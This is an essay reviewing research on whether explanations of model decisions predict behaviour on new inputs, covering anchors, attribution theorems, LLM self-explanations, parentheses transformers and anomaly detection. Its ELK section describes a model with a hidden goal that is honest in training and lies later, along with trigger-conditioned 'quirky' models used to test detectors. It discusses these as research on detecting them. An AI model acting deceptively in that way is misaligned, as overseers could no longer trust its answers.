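LIME, a popular way to explain single decisions, fits a weighted sum of the input's features to the model's behaviour on similar inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, point out that people can't tell where such an explanation stops applying. If a network rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies this to a review containing "not good" will wrongly predict a positive rating.

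Their alternative, an *anchor*, is an if-then rule, such as "if a review contains both 'not' and 'bad', the model will rate it positive". Such a rule has two measures of quality:

- *precision*, the share of the cases it applies to in which its prediction is right;
- *coverage*, the share of all cases it applies to.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 reviews contain both words, and the model rates 19 of them positive. The rule then has 95% precision and 2% coverage. Also requiring the word "movie" might leave 8 reviews, all rated positive, which would raise precision to 100% but cut coverage to 0.8%. The method builds rules one condition at a time and tests them on altered copies of the input. It keeps the rule with the most coverage among those it finds that reach a chosen precision, here 95%.

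An anchor therefore comes with something like an activation condition, which explanations of single decisions usually lack. However, it describes when the model's output is stable, not which heuristic produced it. Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to new cases in data on incomes, reoffending and loans. On average the rules were right 93% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the data and the model, but a typical rule covered only 1% to 29% of cases. Choosing rules to cover as many cases as possible together increased coverage a lot, and ten such rules could cover about half the cases.

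Anchors combine simply, with each one adding the cases it covers. The method has no way to resolve cases where two anchors make different predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues expect such conflicts to be rare and would alert the user to them.

They also tested 26 students who had studied machine learning. The students saw ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. After each stage they predicted the model's output on ten new cases, and could answer "I don't know". These are the results for the income data, where the last column multiplies the other two:

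| Explanations seen | Cases answered | Right when answered | Right out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| One from LIME | 89% | 68% | 61% |
| One anchor | 43% | 100% | 43% |
| Two from LIME | 79% | 90% | 71% |
| Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 54% |

After seeing a single anchor, the students predicted about as many cases correctly as before, but they stopped answering the cases they would have got wrong. LIME led to more correct predictions but also more mistakes. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong prediction would be. The students also had more practice by the time they saw explanations, which may account for some of the improvement.

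### The same examples without explanations

Hase and Bansal designed their forward test to separate the effect of explanations from the effect of seeing examples. Students first studied 16 of a model's decisions without explanations and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 decisions with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. They had to answer every question, so explanations couldn't raise their scores by making them skip the ones they were unsure about. The model was right on half of the test inputs, so a student who always gave the correct answer would predict its output only half the time.

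The study collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students, about film reviews and incomes. It covered five types of explanation, including LIME and anchors. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Explanation | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Most similar stored example | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps to an input that flips the decision | −0.9 | +2.5 |
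| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The average change is 0.2 points in forward simulation and 6.1 in counterfactual simulation. The explanations seem to have helped people predict altered versions of the explained case but hardly helped with unrelated ones. This is only suggestive, because each figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 12 points, and only the 9.5-point change is statistically distinguishable from zero. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of data, LIME improved accuracy on incomes by 11.3 points, and no other change was distinguishable from zero. With twenty comparisons in all, we would expect about one such result by chance.

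Even these gains may not come entirely from the explanations, since the students were making each prediction for the second time. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition.

One of the failures shows the drawback of a narrow rule. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered review began "A teary film", and the model switched to negative. The anchor no longer applied, so it gave the students no basis for predicting the change. The study also found no evidence that students predicted better after explanations they had rated highly.

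### A theorem about feature attribution

Results like these could be due to readers who don't know how to use an explanation. For one common family of explanations, however, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that no way of reading them is reliable in general. Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

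- They are *complete*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on some baseline inputs.
- They are *linear*, which means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

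Suppose two bank models score loan applicants by income alone, with an income of zero as the baseline. Both give a score of 0 at zero income and 10 at £50,000. In the first model, the score rises steadily with income. In the second, it rises to 20 at £40,000 and then falls, passing 10 at £50,000. For an applicant who earns £50,000, earning slightly more would raise the score under the first model and lower it under the second. But completeness requires an attribution of 10 in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution whether earning more would help.

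"No better than random guessing" here means that two probabilities add up to at most 1. The first is the lowest probability, over all models where the score rises, that a reader correctly answers "rises". The second is the lowest probability, over all models where the score falls, that the reader correctly answers "falls". A coin flip gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0 = 1. By the theorem, no method of reading the attribution can bring the total above 1. The theorem covers only the worst case, so a reader could still be right about most models people actually train.

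The proof assumes that, whatever a model does near the explained input, the class of possible models also contains others that do the same there but behave differently further away. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this. If the bank could only use linear models, the second model would be impossible and the attribution would settle the question. The assumption has the same role as the sceptic's premise that many rules fit the explained choices.

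Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to check whether training in practice produces only models on which attributions work well. They used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

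The theorem doesn't apply to every causal explanation. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with a slight change in a feature, isn't complete, and the same paper proves that it reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes. Rerunning the bank's model with a slightly higher income would also answer the applicant's question. Activation patching is also an experiment of this kind, and its effects needn't add up to any particular total, as Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case showed.

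Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that one such experiment, checking whether a model is sensitive to ten features together, could take about 20,000 runs. The theorem applies to a reader with one set of attributions for one input. It leaves open what a reader could learn by pooling attributions from many decisions, the relevant case for whether explanations of single decisions add up to predictions.

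### Asking a language model for its reasons

Language models can explain their answers in words. Such a *stated reason* differs from a per-decision causal explanation because nobody has intervened to check whether the reason affected the answer. It might still help an observer predict the model's other answers.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions. In one task, a model had to judge from a short description whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. A second language model, the predictor, saw the description and the answer, and predicted what the first model would say about a patient who differed in at most two respects. The predictor did this once without the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 such pairs of cases across seven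 datasets, and five different predictors.

With explanations, accuracy rose for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The researchers also report the gain as a share of the room for improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For Claude Opus 4.5, the model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%, removing about 28% of their errors. Across the models, the reduction in errors ranged from 11% to 37%.

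Part of the gain comes from correcting a bias towards expecting the answer to change. When the first model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. Always predicting the original answer would avoid this error, so it would be a useful extra baseline.

Little of the gain depends on the reasons being the model's own. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer, and roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained. The model's own reasons added about one percentage point of accuracy at most.

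An explanation can therefore improve predictions without containing anything specific to the model it is supposed to explain. The stated reasons may still be true, since different models may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways.

Explanations improved predictions on average, but not in every case. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading 6% to 15% of the explanations, although they might have been wrong in some of these cases anyway. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. Explanations removed 43% of errors on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models made predictions worse.

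Explanations also helped less when the new case differed more from the explained one. Stronger predictors benefited less too: Gemini 3 Flash gained about 5 points and Qwen3-32B about 12. Even so, Gemini without explanations (79.4%) was more accurate than Qwen with them (76.9%).

Other recent results are mixed. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar before-and-after test with both people and language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe the findings as positive. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts instead of yes-or-no questions about tables of data. Across five predictors, explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. After further training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because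 the explanations' specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong.

### What the observer already knows

An observer can also predict a model's outputs well just from knowing the task. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography. The classifier was right on half of the test cases. The predictors were given a description of the task and the names of the categories, but none of the classifier's decisions, and they still matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Matching all of its correct answers would score only 50%, so on those datasets they must also have matched more than 40% of its mistakes.

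Adding explanations changed little, whether they were concepts extracted from the classifier's internal activations, scores for individual words, or written rationales. With three of the four predictors the gains were small, and with the fourth the pattern reversed. For one set of medical occupations, a method that described "dentist" with words like "teeth" scored the same as one that used "Professor" and "Faculty". The gains were clearest when the task was to tell apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which the predictors couldn't easily do themselves.

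Hiding the category names doesn't solve the problem. If the predictor has to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1", an explanation can score well by revealing that Class 0 means "surgeon". Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that revealed only what the classes meant, and it scored higher than all the real methods.

Seeing a decision without its explanation can also help predict others. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset. Its explanations helped predictors least, but seeing one of its answers helped them a good deal in predicting the next.

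The evidence therefore supports a real but small benefit from explanations, mostly for cases close to the explained one. Hase and Bansal's comparison suggests that this benefit isn't just due to seeing more examples, but the swapped explanations suggest that much of it comes from general reasoning about the task. To measure how much explanations help, researchers could give one group explained decisions and another group a larger set of unexplained decisions that takes the same time to study. For causes found inside a model, the closest thing to a fair test so far is Zhong and colleagues' experiment with planted rules, where even the best internal tools added only a few points.

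## Can explanations from familiar inputs forecast behaviour on unfamiliar ones?

People who read explanations predicted a model's answers best when the new case was close to the explained one. Out-of-distribution inputs are a much harder test, because rules that produce the same behaviour on every familiar input can produce different behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Heading for the cheese and heading for the corner were two such rules for the maze-solving network. Li and colleagues ran a large experiment to test whether a network's internal activity on familiar inputs shows which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones.

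### Two rules for parentheses

They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit the labels:

- The *counting rule* makes a string true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- The *nesting rule* also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

The training data contained only strings that satisfy both rules, such as "(())", or neither, such as "()))". Either rule therefore gave perfect answers on them, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but aren't properly nested. A model that counts parentheses would call them all true, and a model that checks nesting would call them all false.

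Of the 270 models, 66 labelled every unfamiliar string true. Another 28 labelled at least 90% of the strings false, but only three labelled all of them false. A further 18 followed an unplanned third rule. The other 158 were less consistent, although many leaned clearly towards one rule. Li and colleagues see their results as support for the view that following a rule is all-or-nothing, which seems too strong given how many models fell in between.

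The rule a model learned depended on more than its training data. One-layer models never learned to check nesting, while most two-layer models tended to check it. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training data, could change a model's accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

### Predicting the rule from attention

Each model gives its answer at a marker that follows the last parenthesis. Li and colleagues recorded how strongly each attention head attends from this marker to each position in the string. They call a position a *violation* if the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones up to that point, so the last two positions of "()))" are violations. Some heads attend more to every violation than to any other position, and others do the reverse. A head counts as a *hierarchical head* if it does either on at least 80%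 of the relevant familiar strings.

Only the nesting rule depends on violations, so a model with a hierarchical head should follow that rule on unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the unfamiliar strings false. About a third of the models that behaved this way had no such head, so the method missed them.

The 96% is hard to judge alone because it depends on how common nesting models were. *AUC-ROC* doesn't depend on this. It is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen nesting model higher than a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers calculated it for models they hadn't used to fit the predictors.

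| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with an unseen training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings are the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of *weight decay*, which shrinks a network's weights during training. When the forecaster had seen other models with the same settings, those settings predicted the rule better than anything inside the model. When the researchers held out every model with a particular depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but the attention patterns still helped. Part of the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 probably reflects a harder test, because the random sample included one-layer models, which were easy to classify since they never had a hierarchical head and never learned nesting.

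The five attention statistics, which include how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, don't depend on a definition of a violation. They still predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. Something inside the models clearly indicates the rule on familiar inputs, but a forecaster doesn't have to understand it to predict the rule.

The second setting used 79 larger models that turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. For example, a model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two auxiliaries were always the same word in the training data, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

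The researchers looked for a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Of the 79 models, 59 had one, and 76% of those used the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. Of all the models that used that rule, 85% had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 models used the rule, so always guessing it would be right about 67% of the time. Guessing from whether a model has the head would be right about 72% of the time, a small gain. On held-out models, the head's AUC-ROC was 0.76.

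The head didn't do better, probably because the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every familiar sentence. A head that looks for the first auxiliary would pass the researchers' test, so the label "main auxiliary" has the same ambiguity as the behaviour it should help to predict.

### Heads that predict a rule but weaken it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads cause the behaviour they predict. They forced every head in a model to spread its attention evenly over the string, which removes any attention to violations, and measured the model's accuracy again. The result depended on which of two types of head the model had:

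- A *violation-detecting* head always attends more to violations.
- A *sign-matching* head attends to violations if the string ends on one, and otherwise to the other positions.

Both types of head predicted about equally well that a model would follow the nesting rule. Removing the attention patterns made models with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less, as one would expect if those heads help to implement it. But models with sign-matching heads followed it more, so those heads seem to have made the models less likely to follow the rule, even though their presence predicted that the models would. The researchers got the same pattern when they altered one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average.

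The suppression is real, but it is less of a paradox for forecasting than it first appears, because the researchers had sorted these heads by how they behave on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings became violation-detecting on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, removing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types.

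In the English models, the heads seemed to do nothing. Removing them changed the use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 models remained perfect on familiar sentences. Li and colleagues accept that finding a predictive head that suppresses its own rule shows only that such cases exist.

Li and colleagues also found that removing attention patterns, by evening out attention, substantially changed many models' answers to unfamiliar strings but lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. A researcher who tested these patterns on familiar strings would usually have concluded that they hardly mattered, and would often have been wrong about the unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components make up for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable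 elsewhere.

That correlation may be weak partly because of the measure. If almost every model stays near 99% on familiar strings, there is little variation for the other effect to correlate with. Measuring the change in the logits, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, might have shown which models had moved closer to a mistake.

Li and colleagues conclude that interpretability should also aim to predict behaviour without requiring causal explanations. They compare this to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance through correlations alone. The method's main limitation is that it needs a population of similar models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs someone has already measured. A company with one large model usually has no such population, so it would have to guess what a pattern of attention means. The sign-matching heads show how such a guess can lead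 to a good forecast for the wrong reason. I would be surprised if this happened often.

### A rule that shows up only on unfamiliar strings

The 18 models with the unplanned rule classify an unfamiliar string as true if it begins with "(" and false if it begins with ")". They can't be relying on this heuristic alone for familiar strings, because they score at least 99% on those and the heuristic would score only about 75%. It gets every true string right but only half of the false ones. All 18 are one-layer models trained without weight decay. Of the 30 such models, 60% ended up with this rule, compared with none of the one-layer models trained with weight decay.

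Li and colleagues hypothesise that the heuristic comes from a *vestigial circuit*, a mechanism that was useful early in training and that the model later learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. Weight decay would tend to remove such circuits, which fits the pattern in the 30 models. Many one-layer models that ended up counting also seem to have gone through a stage of judging unfamiliar strings by the first symbol. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the models' behaviour and training history, not from the circuit itself.

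A model could behave the same way without any suppression. Suppose it calls a string true only when the counts are equal *and* the string begins with "(". Every familiar true string passes both tests, and every familiar false string fails the first, so the rule classifies all the training data correctly. The unfamiliar strings all have equal counts, so the rule's answer on them depends only on the first symbol. Early training could have produced the first-symbol test, and weight decay could then have removed it as unnecessary.

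In either case, explanations of familiar choices could easily miss the heuristic. For example, the model labels the familiar string "(())" true. Changing its first symbol gives ")())", which the model labels false, but the change also makes the counts unequal, so the counting rule explains the new label. To isolate the first symbol, a researcher has to keep the counts equal, for example by swapping the first and last symbols to get ")()(". But any string with equal counts that begins with ")" breaks the nesting rule and is therefore unfamiliar, so no comparison between two familiar strings can separate the effect of the first symbol from the effect of the counts.

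Activation patching might do better. A researcher could copy the activations for the first symbol from a string that begins with ")" into the run on "(())" and see whether the answer moves towards false. This would work if the heuristic is always active, but it could fail if the model suppresses it on familiar inputs. The researcher would also need a reason to try this patch, and Li and colleagues noticed the heuristic by looking at answers to unfamiliar strings.

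*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in translation. In its hypothetical training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that makes a model choose the Spanish masculine article "el" could then be responding to doctors or to men. The model would be inferring gender from a profession in the first case and translating a gender specified in the sentence in the second. Only an unfamiliar case, such as a female doctor, distinguishes these explanations.

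They argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They judge that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards. They cite a feature for refusing requests, which researchers found using chat-formatted text but which failed to generalise to ordinary web text. They also rate attention-based methods as failing on prediction, but this looks too harsh given how well attention patterns predicted the nesting rule.

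### Checking for a known mechanism

A forecaster who already has the new input can ask whether the model is processing it in the usual way. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used this idea to predict whether a model's answers are correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

- naming the person who receives something, as in the sentences about Justin and Kelly;
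- PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts;
- RAVEL, which tests recall of facts;
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects;
- UnlearnHP, a test of following instructions.

The researchers changed each task in two ways that shouldn't affect the right answer. These changes included rephrasing the question, adding typos and writing prices in another currency. The model made more mistakes after them. For example, its accuracy at naming the recipient fell from 98% to 71% when they rephrased the sentences.

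Their strongest method is *counterfactual simulation*. For naming the recipient, it works like this:

1. The researchers start from an outline of how the model solves the task. It works out whether the recipient's name came first or second, then outputs the name in that position.
2. They search for the part of the model's activations that stores the position. To do this, they swap candidate parts between familiar prompts and check whether the answer changes as the outline predicts.
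3. They run the model on the new prompt and save the activations of that part.
4. They insert the saved activations into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and leave the other information at that location unchanged.
5. They measure how reliably these runs now give the name in the matching position.

If the recipient comes first in the new prompt, inserting the saved activations should make the familiar sentence in which Jack gives Kelly a basketball end in "Jack" instead. If nearly all the familiar runs change like this, the model has probably computed the position properly, and the researchers predict that it will answer the new prompt correctly. If the results are mixed, the model may have reached its answer in a less reliable way.

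*Value probing* is an alternative that needs less computation because it avoids the additional runs on familiar prompts. The researchers train a simple classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value, here "first" or "second", from the same part of the activations. They then apply it to the new prompt and treat an uncertain reading as a sign that the model's answer is wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence in its answer, and with *correctness probes*, classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using activations that need not have any causal role. They again used AUC-ROC, which in this case is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one. These are the results for one change to each task:

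| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, different examples in prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, added distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

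Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes to the inputs and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Its advantage was much less consistent on familiar inputs. It was nearly perfect at naming the recipient, but the model's confidence did slightly better on MMLU, and correctness probes did better on PriceTag. The known mechanism was most useful when the inputs had changed. This is good evidence that some causal explanations carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

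The method works best when researchers know the task well. The score of 0.856 on PriceTag comes from a version that requires knowing which words in the output express the answer. A version that uses only the first few words scored 0.624, about the same as using the model's confidence. On MMLU, where the researchers knew little more than that the questions were multiple choice, the gain was small.

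A strong cause isn't always a good predictor, either. Huang and colleagues swapped parts of a model's activations and found that the parts that gave them more control over its answer were generally better at predicting its mistakes. But some parts in early layers strongly affected the answer and predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them just as easily when it goes on to make a mistake. If a model reads both prices correctly and then compares them wrongly, checking how it read them won't reveal the error.

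These results support composition less directly than the scores suggest. Counterfactual simulation predicts whether the model's answer is correct, not which answer it gives. It also requires running the model on the new input, which already produces the answer. The method is useful for deciding whether to trust an answer when nobody knows the right one, but it doesn't forecast the model's choice.

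The researchers also assumed that the task stays the same on unfamiliar inputs. This matters for the parentheses models because one that counts will process "))((" exactly as it processes familiar strings, so a check for its usual mechanism would find nothing wrong. Whether its answer is correct depends on whether its designers wanted it to count or to check nesting, which can't be determined from the familiar data.

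### Noticing a cause that nobody has catalogued

Huang and colleagues' methods need a known mechanism for a particular task. A more ambitious aim is to detect any output that an existing explanation doesn't cover. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022, proposes a way to do this. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

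Its main example is a diamond in a vault full of cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show, and in all the training data the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Researchers first explain why the model predicts that the diamond will appear, and call this the "normal reason". If a robber then swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the model still predicts a picture of a diamond, but for a different reason, because the normal one relies on the same object staying in place. The system should flag the prediction even though the picture looks normal.

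Let *f* measure some property of the model's output, such as how safe the diamond appears. On the training data, *f* varies around an average, and the explanation accounts for that variation. For a new input *x*\*, we ask how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and the average comes from the same causes. Looking for strange inputs isn't enough, because a model can process a strange input in the normal way or an ordinary input in a strange way.

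One of Christiano's suggested tests is much like the lamp and the bell. A language model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. In all the familiar cases, it does so because it classifies the first statement as true. A good detector should flag a "yes" that the model gives because of the second statement. The cause would be new, even though the answer would look ordinary in a list of past answers.

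The main obstacle is that the proposal needs a precise definition of an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center didn't yet have. It would also need a way to find explanations in large models, and Christiano thought there was a good chance this would be impossible. In 2026, the centre still described its work as theoretical research on how to produce formal mechanistic explanations of neural networks.

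Other researchers have tested detectors that don't need a full explanation. EleutherAI, an AI research group, trained "quirky" language models that answer as accurately as possible when a prompt begins with "Alice:" but follow an unreliable heuristic when it begins with "Bob:". The heuristic often gives the right answer, so a detector can't rely on mistakes to tell when a model is using it. Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on quirky models, and none worked on every model and task. Even a detector that succeeds on these models might be reacting to the unfamiliar name in the prompt instead of to the heuristic.

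A detector could also raise too many alarms. Suppose a fire breaks out near the vault and a sprinkler that never ran in the training data saves the diamond. The diamond is really there, but not for the normal reason. A narrow definition of "normal" would make the system flag harmless events all the time, while a broad one might let the robber's fake through. Christiano's proposal leaves open how broad the definition should be.

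It's also unclear what counts as a new reason in a model that pursues a hidden goal. Such a model might give honest answers in training because honesty serves its goal, and later give false ones because lying serves it better. One could say it acted for the same reason both times. Christiano hopes the two cases would still look different. In training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. When it later starts lying, its answers change because its strategy has changed.

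Heuristic-driven models avoid this problem, but the parentheses models reveal another one. When a model that requires equal counts and an opening parenthesis at the start calls ")()(" false, a good detector should flag the answer, because familiar strings were false only when their counts were unequal. When a counting model calls "))((" true, the detector should not flag it, because equal counts are the model's normal reason for that answer. Yet the answer is a serious mistake for anyone who wanted the model to check nesting. A detector of this kind finds only new causes, so it misses familiar ones that have unwanted effects in new situations.

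### A contest on olympiad problems

Most of these tests use small models or simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets out a public contest on a harder version of the problem. Entrants get a mathematical problem, a language model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. The models come from top entries to the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for AI systems.

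Mathematicians create the changed problems by turning each original into a template. In a problem about a triangle, for example, the organisers can vary the side lengths and calculate the new answer automatically. If the model gets most of the variants wrong, the organisers label its solution to the original as not robust. They plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing, with at least eight models, which gives about 240 test cases.

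The organisers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. Guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that reads the model's internal activations was right 58.4% of the time (±7.5 points), and one that uses signs of uncertainty in the model's written reasoning was right 69.2% of the time (±10.1 points). The second method looks less deeply into the model but scored higher, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure of the difference.

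An entrant could score well in this contest without an explanation. The rules allow entrants to use token probabilities and other statistics about the model's outputs as well as its internals. The Fields Model Initiative's contest website, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, also describes pairing problems with either a model that passes all the robustness checks or one that fails at least one. If the same few models keep appearing in the same role, an entrant could do well just by recognising the model. Guessing from the model's identity alone would therefore be an important baseline, much as guessing from the training settings was for the parentheses models.

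Submissions close in October 2026, and the organisers plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December, so there are no results yet.
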